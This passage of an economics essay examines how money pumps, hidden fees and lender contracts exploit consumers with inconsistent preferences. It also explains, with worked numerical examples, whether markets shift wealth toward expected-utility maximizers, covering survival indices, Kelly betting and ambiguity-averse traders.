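The theorem covers consumers whose tastes change over time, but not those with cyclic preferences among goods, and it wasn't designed for violations of independence or for ambiguity aversion. Even for the consumers it covers, it guarantees only that trading won't leave them with less of everything.

Laibson gives the example of a woman with Naif's tastes who foresees her own behaviour perfectly. She starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days and, after trading in a competitive market, consumes 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, so there is no Dutch book. But on each of the three days, she would have preferred the original amounts. She can't keep to them because on day two she will spend two-thirds of whatever remains. On day one, she gives that day as much weight as the other two together, so she consumes half her wealth and carries 3 units into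 day two instead of 3.5. Naif would do the same, so her foresight makes no difference here. Her wealth falls relative to a more patient rival's, even though every trade was at a fair price.

A binding contract signed on day one would solve her problem. However, if a borrower is even slightly wrong about her future self-control, lenders can use such contracts against her. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka's *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets* describes a model in which lenders compete until they make no profit. A borrower chooses a loan now and repays it over two later periods. When the first payment falls due, she will give the second payment only a fraction of its proper weight, but when she takes the loan, she underestimates how much she will discount that payment.

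Suppose the burden of repaying x in any period is x²/2, the interest rate is zero, and when the first payment falls due she gives the second payment half its proper weight. If she understands this, she borrows 2 and signs a contract that makes her repay 1 in each period, for a net benefit of 2 − ½ − ½ = 1. If she is too optimistic, a lender offers her 3 and lets her choose later between repaying 1.73 in the first period and nothing in the second, or 1 in the first and 2 in the second. She signs because she expects to choose the first option, which would give her a net benefit of 1.5. When the first payment falls due, she chooses the second option, and her net benefit is 0.5.

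The lender would lose money on the first option, but no borrower takes it. This works however small the borrower's mistake is, because the lender sets the options so that the borrower will be exactly indifferent between them when she chooses. If she expects even slightly more self-control than she will have, she expects to repay early. Gottlieb and Zhang object that models of this kind generally have only three periods, which is unrealistic if a period is meant to last no more than a day.

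The borrower badly misjudged the loan, but she lost no money to the lender, since she received 3 and repaid 3. Selection based on wealth would work against her only if the extra debt led her to spend more or earn less than her rivals. An exploited agent's losses by her own standards can therefore be much larger than the losses that change her share of wealth.

### Hidden fees

Hidden fees take money from people even when no firm makes a profit. In a model by Xavier Gabaix and Laibson, which Laibson summarizes, banks charge for extra services that some customers don't anticipate. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run. Half the customers fail to foresee $60 of fees, and the other half avoid them through effort worth $10. Competition pushes the up-front price down to $70, where the bank breaks even. Naive customers pay $130 in total, while the others pay $70 and spend the $10 worth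 of effort, so the naive customers lose wealth relative to the others.

A rival bank would not win customers by exposing the fees. It would have to charge $100 to cover its costs, while customers who knew about the fees could stay at the old bank and avoid them for a total of $80. Laibson calls this the curse of education: customers who learn to avoid the fees become unprofitable, even for the firm that taught them.

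Heidhues and colleagues show how banks can also make a profit. Suppose the hidden fees rise to $150. If all customers were naive, competing banks would offer them $50 to open an account and would break even. But a bonus can also attract people who will take it and avoid every fee. If opening and abandoning an account takes effort that these people value at $10, a bonus above $10 attracts them, and the bank loses more than $110 on each. When half the people a bonus could attract are like this, no bank offers more than $10, and each bank keeps $40 a year from every naive customer. Heidhues and colleagues consider this realistic for retail finance. They cite a finding that German banks earned €2,560 per customer per year from securities transactions. Even if an account cost €1,500 to run, a bank would have to give each new customer more than €1,000 to compete that profit away.

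Evidence from online auctions suggests that hidden charges raise what buyers pay. Laibson reports a study of 76 iPod auctions in which adding $1 to the shipping fee raised the seller's total revenue by an estimated $1.13 when the fee was hidden and by 66 cents when the listing disclosed it.

A customer who pays a hidden fee need not violate expected utility, because she may have coherent preferences and a false belief about the fee. Hidden fees transfer wealth from uninformed people to informed ones, so an EU agent who doesn't read contracts carefully loses money to a non-EU agent who does.

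### Sellers who set the rules

Ambiguity-averse agents violate expected utility even when they understand the offers they face. Bose and Daripa (2009), in *A dynamic mechanism and surplus extraction under ambiguity*, studied auctions where ambiguity-averse bidders know what an item is worth to them but have only a vague idea of what it is worth to others. They showed that a modified Dutch auction, where the price falls in steps until someone buys, can extract almost all of the bidders' surplus (the difference between what the item is worth to them and what they pay). In the best single-round auctions, however, all participating bidders except those with the lowest valuations keep some surplus, even if they are ambiguity-averse.

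*Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment* (Bose and Mutuswami, 2012) applies the same method to one buyer and one seller, which makes it easier to follow. A buyer values a painting at $100. The seller has a secret minimum price, and the buyer's best guess is that it is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The price starts at $100 and falls by 10 cents at a time. If the price drops below the seller's minimum, the sale is off.

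A risk-neutral EU buyer waits until the price reaches $50, because $50 maximizes her gain multiplied by her chance of getting the painting. The maxmin buyer puts 95 percent of the weight on her best guess and allows that the other 5 percent could lie anywhere. If she made a single sealed bid, she would also choose $50, because her doubt lowers every bid's chance of success by the same proportion.

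When the price falls, she applies her doubt again at every step. The worst case is always that the remaining 5 percent lies just below the current price, so that she runs a 5 percent risk of losing the painting by waiting for the next 10-cent drop. At $60, she would rather take a certain gain of $40 than hold out for $50. She therefore knows at $60.10 that she would buy at $60, so waiting would save her only 10 cents, which isn't worth the risk. The same reasoning applies at $60.20 and at every higher price until her gain is too small to be worth protecting, so she buys as soon as the price falls to $98.10.

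By the best guess that both buyers share, the maxmin buyer gains about $1.86 on average, while the EU buyer gains $25. The maxmin buyer pays $98.10 because she correctly predicts her later choices, so foresight doesn't protect her. She could avoid the loss by giving a friend binding instructions to buy at $50. She never pays more than the painting is worth to her, so this isn't a money pump. But if its value to her is its resale price, her wealth grows much more slowly than the EU buyer's.

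The method depends on the seller's control over the sale. If another shop sold the same painting for $60, the buyer would go there. Sellers can also exploit traits other than ambiguity aversion by spreading a sale over time. In *Dynamic Pricing of Information*, Chen, Ishida and Suen (2025) study a data seller whose buyers have different private information and so expect the same payment schedule to cost them different amounts. Under some conditions, the seller can take the whole surplus.

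### Pumps in open markets

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by asking one earlier buyer how it went. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and has an even chance of paying $1.50. Half of those who ask hear from a winner and buy, losing 25 cents on average. The seller doesn't need to know anything about individual buyers or trade with any of them twice, as long as new buyers keep arriving.

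Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can happen through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. After meeting someone who resold the asset at a profit, a person may buy it at a price that no reasonable forecast would justify. Laibson and Yariv's theorem does not show that competition protects such people, because it assumes that everyone knows future prices.

Other agents violate the axioms of expected utility but are still safe from money pumps. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally defined invulnerability to pumps and added a requirement they call maximal opportunism. The second requirement matters because an agent that refused every trade would be safe but would never gain anything. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. *On money pumps* also gives two conditions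 which, combined with maximal opportunism, imply that the agent's choices follow a consistent ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle.

### What an exploiter needs

Someone running a money pump has to know what the victim prefers. If the dealer thinks the collector's cycle runs the other way, she will refuse his first offer, and if he charges more than 1 coin, she will refuse all of them. Hidden fees require less knowledge, because the naive customers identify themselves by paying. Firms can also make informed guesses about who is naive. Laibson cites a study of mailed credit card offers, which found that issuers targeted less educated customers with low introductory rates and high late fees.

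The exploiter also needs enough trades to cover the cost of finding a victim. If a dealer spends 20 coins learning the collector's tastes and earns 3 coins a cycle, he makes no profit until the seventh cycle. Like the lottery seller, an exploiter can also rely on a supply of new victims instead of trading repeatedly with one person.

A seller needs market power to keep prices above cost, and the pumps that work on agents with foresight require even more of it. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) presents one such pump for agents with cyclic preferences. In the version described earlier, the collector already owns A but has to pay 1 coin to keep it and stop trading. A shopkeeper can't charge people for keeping what they own, so the dealer must have some control over the collector's options. The dealer who sold a promise not to offer a free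 exchange would have lost $9 on average by carrying out his threat to offer it, because the gamble he gave away was worth more than the money he got back. The promise is worth buying only if the agent believes that he would accept that loss.

Finally, the victim has to keep making the same mistake. A collector who stops trading after one cycle has lost only 3 coins. But people don't always learn from experience. Heidhues and colleagues cite a study of gym members who had chosen a contract that cost them more than paying per visit would have. Experience did little to improve their choices, apparently because they overestimated both how often they had gone and how often they would go.

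## Do markets shift wealth to expected-utility maximizers?

An investor can fall behind other investors even if nobody tries to exploit her. If two people with equal savings buy different assets at the same prices, one will usually end up richer, and over many years the gap can grow very large. According to the market selection hypothesis, this process gradually moves wealth to people who decide rationally.

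### Firms that maximize profit

The hypothesis began as a defence of the assumption that firms maximize profit, against critics who objected that managers lack the information to do so. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace this defence to three economists. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make money survive and firms that lose it disappear, whatever their managers' reasoning. He added that survivors only need to do better than their actual rivals, so they may not be maximizing profit. Stephen Enke claimed in 1951 that when competition is strong enough, only firms close to maximum profit survive, so economists can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximize profit. In 1953, Milton Friedman wrote that a business that doesn't maximize its returns will tend to lose resources and can survive only if outsiders keep adding more.

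When earnings are uncertain, the opposite can happen. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models firms that go bankrupt when their capital runs out. A profit-maximizing manager maximizes the expected total of dividends, giving less weight to later ones. Returns diminish as the firm grows, so above a certain level of capital, a dollar is worth more to the owners as a dividend, and the manager pays out the excess. Because the firm's capital never exceeds that level, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it, and such a run is certain to occur eventually.

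A firm that keeps more of its earnings may survive forever. Suppose a firm has capital of 50, earns 10 a year on average with a standard deviation of 20, and pays out 6 a year. Under the standard formula for such a process, it has a 63 percent chance of never going bankrupt. Investors will finance such firms as long as they offer the market rate of return, even if a different manager could have paid more. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms are diverse enough, practically none of the firms that survive for a long time will be maximizing profit.

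This result is about firms, though, not their owners' wealth. The owners of a bankrupt profit maximizer received larger dividends while it operated, and they may have invested that money elsewhere.

Even when profit maximizers survive, economists can't assume that the economy behaves as if every firm had maximized profit from the start. Tjalling Koopmans warned in 1957 that anyone who believes in selection should model the selection process. In Blume and Easley's 2002 model, only profit maximizers remain once the economy settles, but it may never settle, because each shift of capital between firms changes prices and therefore which firms are profitable. Inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors*, adds that a firm with market power can improve its relative position by giving up some profit, if doing so hurts its rivals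 more.

### Betting at fixed odds

Investors pose a similar problem, which is easiest to see in a casino. Suppose that in each round a bettor has a 60 percent chance of winning an even-money bet and can stake any fraction f of her wealth. Her long-run growth rate is 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f), which is highest when f is 0.2. Staking that fraction is the Kelly betting mentioned earlier, which John Kelly published in 1956. The table compares bettors who all know the true odds.

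| Bettor | Stake | Growth rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| EU, logarithmic utility | 20% | 0.0201 |
| EU, utility of −1/wealth | 10.1% | 0.0151 |
| Logarithmic utility, but weights the 60% chance as 55% | 10% | 0.0150 |
| EU, square-root utility | 38.5% | 0.0011 |
| EU, utility equal to wealth | 100% | Ruin |

The bettor in the third row has rank-dependent preferences, which cost her money. After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly bettor typically has about 160 times as much as she does. But her results are almost the same as those of the cautious EU bettor in the second row, because growth depends on the size of the stake, not the reasons for it. She also does far better than the two EU bettors who take more risk.

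The bettor whose utility equals her wealth bets all her money because each dollar she bets returns $1.20 on average. Her chance of still having any money after ten rounds is 0.6 percent. Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that, with probability one, no strategy has a higher long-run growth rate than Kelly betting.

Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, gives an upper limit on the growth that a Kelly bettor loses by having the wrong probabilities. This limit is the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far a belief is from the truth. If the true probability of winning is p and the bettor believes q, the distance is

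p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For p = 0.6 and q = 0.55 it is 0.0051, which equals the gap between the first and third rows of the table. Weighting a 60 percent chance as 55 percent therefore costs as much in this game as believing the chance is 55 percent.

### A market with two states

Market prices depend on how much wealth each trader has to invest, unlike a casino's odds, which stay the same however much its customers win. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) studies this dependence in a simple economy with two possible states, A and B. Suppose A occurs with probability 0.6 in each period, independently of earlier periods. Traders can buy one security that pays only in A and another that pays only in B.

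All the traders are EU maximizers with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. The discount factor is the number by which a trader multiplies the value of consumption for each period she waits for it. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 consumes 5 percent of her wealth each period and invests the rest, dividing it between the two securities in proportion to her beliefs.

Suppose Ann correctly believes A has a probability of 0.6, while Ben believes it is 0.5. Each invests $100. Ann puts $60 on A and $40 on B, and Ben puts $50 on each. Together they put $110 of the $200 on A, so the security for A costs 55 cents per dollar of payoff and the security for B costs 45 cents. These prices are the average of the two traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If A occurs, Ann collects $109 and Ben $91. If B occurs, Ann collects $89 and Ben $111.

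These changes in wealth follow the same formula as Bayesian learning. Imagine a statistician who thinks the probability of A is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5. After A occurs once, she should be 54.5 percent confident that it is 0.6, and Ann's share of total wealth is also 54.5 percent. The two numbers remain equal in every later period, so the price of the security for A always equals the statistician's forecast, even though Ann and Ben never change their beliefs.

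Each time A occurs, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's is multiplied by 1.2, and each time B occurs, by 0.8. The Kelly bettor's wealth changes by the same factors after a win or a loss, so the natural logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.0201 a period. This is also the Kullback–Leibler distance of Ben's belief from the truth. After 500 periods, Ann typically has more than 20,000 times as much as Ben, but after 100 periods there is still about an 18 percent chance that Ben is richer. If a period were a year, selection would take centuries to separate them reliably.

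If nobody's belief is correct, this process can make prices less accurate. Suppose Ann leaves the market and is replaced by Cal, who believes that A has a probability of 0.7. While Ben and Cal are equally rich, their errors cancel out and the price is exactly right. But Ben's belief is slightly closer to the truth (0.0201 away, compared with 0.0226 for Cal's), so he eventually owns nearly everything and the price settles at 0.5. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, distinguish this kind of selection from the balancing of different beliefs, which can make a market more accurate than any one trader. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* argues that in standard models, selection destroys whatever accuracy came from balancing. The paper looks for conditions that preserve the balance, using a model in which some traders' beliefs depend on the market consensus.

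### The survival index

Patience also affects who gains wealth, because patient traders save more. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy into a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − Kullback–Leibler distance of belief from truth.

| Trader | Discount factor | Belief about A | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.95 | 0.6 | −0.0513 |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.0714 |
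| A more patient Ben | 0.98 | 0.5 | −0.0403 |

Ben needs a discount factor only about 2 percent higher than Ann's to make up for his false belief. The more patient Ben in the table drives Ann out of the market, and the price then settles at 0.5 even though she knew the truth.

In these models, a trader survives if her consumption doesn't shrink to zero in the long run. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions*, proved that among traders who have the same discount factor and choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper most. In a 2006 paper, Blume and Easley extended the result to a much wider class of economies. For traders with fixed beliefs, the theorem holds that anyone whose survival index is lower than someone else's will vanish. As Blume and Easley set it out, it assumes that:

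- every trader lives forever and maximizes expected utility, which is a discounted sum over periods;
- each trader values additional consumption less as she consumes more, and values it without limit as her consumption approaches zero;
- markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy consumption for any future period, conditional on anything that might happen before then;
- the economy's total resources always stay between two fixed positive limits;
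- no trader gives zero probability to something that can happen.

The proof is short. A trader who plans well buys consumption for each possible history until its marginal utility (the value of a little more consumption), multiplied by her discount factor for that date and her probability for that history, is proportional to its price. Everyone faces the same prices, so dividing Ben's condition by Ann's removes them. After t periods, the ratio of Ben's marginal utility to Ann's is

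constant × (Ann's discount factor / Ben's)ᵗ × (Ann's probability for the actual history / Ben's).

By the law of large numbers, the logarithm of this ratio, divided by t, approaches Ann's survival index minus Ben's. If Ann's index is higher, the ratio goes to infinity. Total resources are limited, so Ann's consumption is too, and her marginal utility can't fall to zero. Ben's marginal utility must therefore go to infinity, so his consumption goes to zero.

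The index doesn't include a trader's attitude to risk. This seems to conflict with the table of bettors, but unlike the bettors, these traders choose how much to save. Suppose Ben still owns almost everything, so the price stays near 0.5. A small trader with square-root utility knows the true probability. She stakes too much, like the bettor in the table, so her portfolio grows only 0.0011 a period faster than Ben's. But she finds the market so attractive that she saves 98.8 percent of her wealth, while Ben saves 95 percent. With the extra saving, she gains on him at 0.0403 a period, twice as fast as Ann would.

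Under the theorem's assumptions, wealth moves towards accurate and patient traders. This doesn't show that obeying the expected-utility axioms helps traders gain wealth, because every trader in the model already obeys them. The axioms also barely restrict forecasts. Blume and Easley show that any rule for turning past events into forecasts, however foolish, could be used by a Bayesian with suitable starting beliefs. The theorem also leaves out ambiguity-averse traders, who may have no single set of probabilities to compare with the true ones.

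Even traders who learn the truth can vanish. Suppose two Bayesians have the same discount factor and both eventually learn the true probabilities, but one starts with a model that has one more unknown number to estimate. She learns slightly more slowly, and the ratio of her rival's wealth to hers grows roughly as the square root of the number of periods. The general theory for traders who learn is less secure than the result for fixed beliefs. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich* (Massari 2013) gives a counterexample to the 2006 paper's theorem on when a trader must vanish if discount factors differ and traders learn.

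If several traders share the highest index, prices may never settle. Suppose Ben's patience exactly offsets his false belief. The logarithm of the ratio of his wealth to Ann's then has no tendency to rise or fall on average. Each of them will own almost everything at some times and almost nothing at others, so prices will swing between those implied by his belief and those implied by hers.

### Missing markets and growing economies

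If markets are incomplete, a trader with more accurate beliefs may have no way to bet on them. Blume and Easley construct an example with only one asset, which always doubles the money invested in it. One trader expects it to double her money, while another is always sure it will triple his. Both have square-root utility and a discount factor of about 0.35, so the accurate trader saves a quarter of her wealth each period and the optimist saves three-eighths of his. They earn the same return, so the ratio of his wealth to hers grows by half every period. Her share of their combined wealth falls from one half to 2.5 percent in nine periods.

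The optimist would lose if the accurate trader could buy a security that paid only when the asset doubled, because he would sell it to her for almost nothing. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and it depends on the traders' utility function. With logarithmic utility, both would save the same share of their wealth whatever return they expected. With utility of −1/consumption, the optimist would save less than the accurate trader, because he thinks he can provide for the future with less. Blume and Easley report Sandroni's observation that traders with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs have an advantage even in incomplete markets. Traders with other utility functions can be driven out even if they are patient and have correct beliefs. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay gave an example of this in a market with only money and one risky asset.

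The theorem can also fail when the economy grows without limit. Suppose total resources grow at a rate g, and a trader's marginal utility is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. A trader with a higher γ cares more about keeping her consumption steady. Blume and Easley calculate that survival then depends on a trader's old survival index plus (1 − γ)g. If Ann has a γ of 3 and the economy grows by 2 percent a period, her index falls from −0.0513 to −0.0913, because she expects to be richer later and so consumes more now. Ben, with logarithmic utility, has a γ of 1 and stays at −0.0714, so he drives her out despite his false belief. In a shrinking economy, a high γ would be an advantage.

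*Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev 2012) studies growing economies where traders estimate the growth rate from a public signal. If all the traders overestimate the signal's quality, the one whose estimate is closest to the truth wins. But if some overestimate it and others underestimate it, a trader who wrongly dismisses the signal as pure noise can outlast one who trusts it far too much.

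### Can noise traders survive?

Noise traders trade on signals that contain no information. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed in 1990 that noise traders can earn higher average returns than informed traders because they take more risk. But the model fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it couldn't be used to study whether they survive. In a 1991 paper, the same economists argued that overconfident noise traders could come to dominate the market. Each one's share of wealth would almost certainly fall in the end, but a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the share of the whole group.

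Blume and Easley object that this argument misuses the law of large numbers. A simplified version of their reply uses the earlier bet with a 60 percent chance of winning. A thousand noise traders are certain of winning, so they stake everything in each round. A thousand informed traders stake 20 percent of their money. Each trader starts with $1 and bets separately. After ten rounds, about six noise traders should still have money, with $1,024 each. The noise traders' expected total is about $6,200, compared with about $1,480 for the informed traders. But after twenty rounds, there is a 96 percent chance that every noise trader has lost everything.

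If there were infinitely many noise traders, the group's share of wealth would approach 100 percent because some winners would always be left, but with any finite number the share eventually falls to zero. Blume and Easley conclude that we should fix the number of traders first and then look at the long run, because no real market has infinitely many. They are right about the long run, but it may take a long time to arrive. A million of these reckless traders would last about 27 rounds, and less extreme noise traders would last much longer. If new ones kept arriving, the group might never disappear.

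Blume and Easley also point out that prices in the 1991 model don't respond to what the noise traders do. In a real market, if noise traders came to own most of the wealth, prices would reflect their mistakes, and informed traders could profit by betting against them. Noise traders have a better chance of surviving where informed traders can't place such bets, as in the example of the optimist who saved more.

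### Coherent traders who lose to incoherent ones

In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley dropped the assumption that traders maximize anything. They gave each trader a rule for how much to save and a rule for how to divide the savings among securities. They showed that wealth moves towards the trader whose rules make her share of total wealth grow fastest on average. If the same trader's rules always do this, she ends up with all the wealth. A trader has the highest possible growth rate if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and divides her savings according to the true probabilities. Her behaviour is consistent with maximizing expected logarithmic utility, with accurate beliefs and a high discount factor.

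However, many other EU traders grow more slowly, and Blume and Easley note that a trader following rules no rational trader would use can drive them out. Suppose Eve saves 95 percent of her wealth, as Ben does, but each period throws away 1 percent of her savings and invests the rest, 60 percent on A and 40 percent on B. No one who wants more consumption would throw savings away, because keeping them would provide more in every state. Eve's waste lowers her growth rate by 0.0101 a period, but Ben's false belief lowers his by 0.0201. Eve therefore gains on him at 0.0101 a period whatever the prices are, and his share of wealth goes to zero even though he obeys every axiom.

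In this example, wasting 1 percent of one's savings every period through incoherence does about as much damage as believing that A has a probability of 0.53 when the true probability is 0.6. Eve would still lose to Ann, who has the same savings rate and beliefs but wastes nothing.

A trader doesn't need a utility function to do well, either. Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Reiner Schenk-Hoppé studied simple portfolio rules, which put a fixed fraction of wealth into each asset regardless of current prices. In 2005, they and Rabah Amir found a rule that drives out all the others, provided that everyone reinvests the same fraction of their wealth and the other investors' combined portfolio doesn't end up matching the rule's. An investor following this rule works out each asset's share of the total payoff in every state, averages those shares using the true probabilities, and divides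 her wealth in the resulting proportions.

Suppose asset X pays 3 in state A and 1 in state B, while asset Y pays 1 in A and 3 in B. X provides three-quarters of the total payoff in A and a quarter in B. If A has a probability of 0.6, the investor puts 0.6 × ¾ + 0.4 × ¼ = 55 percent of her wealth into X and 45 percent into Y. She needs to know the true probabilities, but she doesn't need to forecast prices or know her risk tolerance.

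## Can investors who violate expected utility survive in markets?

A trader's survival index depends on her discount factor and probabilities. But a maxmin trader has no single set of probabilities, and a trader with Allais's preferences doesn't weight outcomes by the probabilities she has. To compare them with EU traders, economists ask what beliefs and discount factor would lead an EU trader to buy the same things. Depending on how they depart from expected utility, non-EU traders can lose everything to EU traders who know the true odds, or take everything from them.

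### Effective beliefs and discount factors

Suppose a trader consumes $100 today and spends $95 on claims to consumption next period, with $57 going to claims that pay in state A and $38 to claims that pay in state B. An EU trader with logarithmic utility would make the same choices if her discount factor were 0.95 and she gave A a probability of 57/95, or 0.6. Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, calls 0.95 the trader's effective discount factor and 0.6 her effective belief. We can calculate both for any trader, whatever her reasons.

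Each trader then has an index for the current period:

ln(effective discount factor) − Kullback–Leibler distance of effective belief from truth.

This index, unlike the ordinary survival index, can change with prices, and therefore with the distribution of wealth. If one trader's index is higher than her rival's at all the prices that can arise, the rival vanishes. If each trader has the higher index whenever the other owns nearly all the wealth, both survive.

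Other economists use the same method but keep the trader's own utility function instead of the logarithm. They look for the belief and discount factor that would lead an expected-utility trader with that function to make the same choices, and these can differ from the ones found with the logarithm.

### Judging by the worst case

In *Living with ambiguity*, Condie (2008) studied maxmin traders who compete with EU traders. Suppose state A has a true probability of 0.6. Ann, from the previous section, knows this. Mia, a maxmin trader, thinks the probability could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Both have logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, and for simplicity, both plan one period at a time. A claim to $1 in A and a claim to $1 in B together cost $1.

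First, suppose there is no aggregate risk, so total wealth is the same in both states. If Mia held more claims on A than on B, her worst case would be a 0.5 probability of A, so she does this only if a claim on A costs less than 50 cents. Likewise, she holds more claims on B only if a claim on A costs more than 70 cents. At any price in between, she holds equal amounts of both. Ann holds equal amounts only at 60 cents, so the market clears at that price. Mia then spends 60 percent of her savings on A, just as an EU trader with the correct belief would. She keeps her share of wealth forever, but she doesn't affect the price.

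Now suppose the total is 50 percent larger in A than in B. Someone has to hold the extra claims on A, so the price of a claim on A falls. It would be 50 cents if Ann owned everything, and it is lower the more Mia owns. Below 50 cents, Mia buys some of the extra claims. She will then consume more in A than in B, so she judges her portfolio by the lowest probability of A, 0.5. She therefore acts exactly like Ben, the EU trader who believed A had a probability of 0.5, and her wealth shrinks relative to Ann's at a rate of 0.0201 a period.

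Mia also loses if she refuses to take any risk. Suppose the total is only 20 percent larger in A. As Ann grows richer, the price of a claim on A approaches 55.6 cents, and Mia holds equal amounts of both claims. She then spends 55.6 percent of her savings on A, as if she believed its probability was 0.556. Ann holds all the extra risk and earns the reward for it, so she gains on Mia at 0.0040 a period. At that rate, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Mia's typically grows 56-fold in 1,000 periods.

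Condie proved a general version of this result. As Blume and Easley summarize it, maxmin traders vanish if there is aggregate risk, some EU trader has correct beliefs, and the truth lies strictly inside the maxmin traders' set of probabilities. But if Mia's range ran from 0.6 to 0.8, she would act on 0.6 whenever she consumed more in A, and she would keep up with Ann.

The same reasoning applies to the pessimistic rank-dependent agent from the first section, who makes Allais's choices and has π(p) = p^1.25. She gives A a weight of 0.528 when she is better off in A and 0.682 when she is better off in B. In a market with two states and logarithmic utility, she chooses exactly as a maxmin trader whose probabilities for A range from 0.528 to 0.682. Ann will therefore drive her out too if there is enough aggregate risk to move the price away from the true odds.

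These defeats depend on Ann knowing the truth. Suppose Mia's only rival is Cal, the EU trader who believes A has a probability of 0.7, and the total is again 20 percent larger in A. Mia's effective belief then stays between 0.5 and 0.66, so it is never more than 0.0201 from the truth, while Cal's is always 0.0226 away. Mia therefore drives him out, even though only she violates independence.

*Living with ambiguity* also shows that when ambiguity-averse investors do influence prices, they look the same in the data as pessimistic EU investors. So we can't tell from market prices alone whether the investors who survive violate EU.

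### Caution that raises saving

Mia's contest with Ann wasn't quite fair, because Ann knew the odds and Mia didn't. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015) designed a fairer one in *Survival with ambiguity*, where all traders have the same discount factor and the same correct beliefs. Some are EU traders, and others have the smooth form of ambiguity aversion.

Suppose a hidden coin flip sets the probability of A at either 0.8 or 0.4 each period. Traders can bet on A and B but not on the coin, and past results don't help them predict the next flip. An EU trader averages the two probabilities to get 0.6 and doesn't care about the coin. A smooth trader dislikes having her prospects depend on it.

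Suppose a smooth trader's expected future utility is 25 if A has a probability of 0.8 and 16 if A has a probability of 0.4. Like the smooth agent in the first section, she takes the square roots of these values before averaging them. This changes her behaviour in two ways.

- **Beliefs.** She weights each possibility by the slope of the square root there, which is 0.1 at 25 and 0.125 at 16. She therefore acts as if the worse odds had a 0.125/0.225, or 55.6 percent, chance of applying. Her effective belief about A is 0.444 × 0.8 + 0.556 × 0.4 = 0.578.
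- **Saving.** The average of the two slopes is 0.1125. The average square root is 4.5, so she would accept a certain utility of 20.25 in place of her uncertain prospects, and the slope there is 0.1111. Her effective discount factor is her actual one multiplied by 0.1125/0.1111, or 1.0125. This raises it from 0.95 to 0.962.

Her extra saving adds 0.0124 a period and her distorted belief subtracts only 0.0010, so she gains on an EU trader with the same beliefs and discount factor.

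Other smooth traders may save only as much as an EU trader, or less. The table compares three smooth traders who face the same prospects and are equally averse to ambiguity at a utility of 20. They differ in how their aversion changes as their expected utility rises.

| Trader | Effective discount factor | Effective belief about A | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 0.950 | 0.600 | −0.0513 |
| Smooth, decreasing aversion (√y) | 0.962 | 0.578 | −0.0399 |
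| Smooth, constant aversion (−e^(−0.025y)) | 0.950 | 0.578 | −0.0523 |
| Smooth, increasing aversion (120y − y²) | 0.944 | 0.577 | −0.0588 |

The figures are for a single period and would change with the traders' wealth, but the pattern in the effective discount factors is general. In their 2012 draft, Guerdijkova and Sciubba prove that constant absolute ambiguity aversion leaves the discount factor unchanged, while functions such as the square root and the logarithm raise it whenever the trader's prospects depend on the hidden odds. They explain that saving increases especially sharply when wealth is close to zero, which keeps the trader's consumption from dwindling away.

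The condition for survival compares the trader's absolute ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, with their prudence toward ambiguity, −φ‴/φ″, where φ is the function the trader applies to expected utilities. *Prudence with Respect to Ambiguity* (Baillon, 2017) explains the parallel with ordinary risk. Under expected utility, a person is prudent if their utility function has a positive third derivative, and prudence is crucial to precautionary saving.

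If prudence equals aversion, as it does for the exponential function in the table, the trader's effective discount factor doesn't change. If prudence is higher than aversion, she saves more than an EU trader. If prudence is more than twice aversion, the extra saving always outweighs the harm from her distorted beliefs.

The threshold of two comes from averaging, over the true odds, the logarithm of the product of her effective discount factor and her effective belief. Her average minus an EU trader's is at least the mean of ln φ′ across the possible expected utilities, minus ln φ′ at the certain utility she would accept in their place. This lower bound can't be negative if ln φ′ is a convex function of φ, and differentiating twice shows that it is convex exactly when prudence is at least twice aversion. For the square root, prudence is 3/(2y) and aversion is 1/(2y), so the ratio is three.

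Guerdijkova and Sciubba's theorem covers economies where ambiguity is large and persistent. Traders whose ambiguity aversion decreases, and whose prudence is more than twice their aversion, almost surely survive against EU traders with correct beliefs. If there is also aggregate risk, they drive those EU traders out of the market and determine prices in the long run. Beker (2016), in *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, states the theorem with prudence at least twice aversion, which would include the logarithm. Traders with constant or increasing ambiguity aversion survive only if there is no aggregate risk.

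Ambiguity aversion doesn't matter in the long run if traders can learn the odds. If the coin were flipped only once, at the start, everyone would eventually work out whether A had a probability of 0.8 or 0.4. Smooth traders would survive, but they would end up behaving like EU traders and have no lasting effect on prices. Ambiguity aversion also doesn't matter in the long run if there is no aggregate risk, because each trader can then arrange to consume the same amount whatever happens.

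### Separating risk from time

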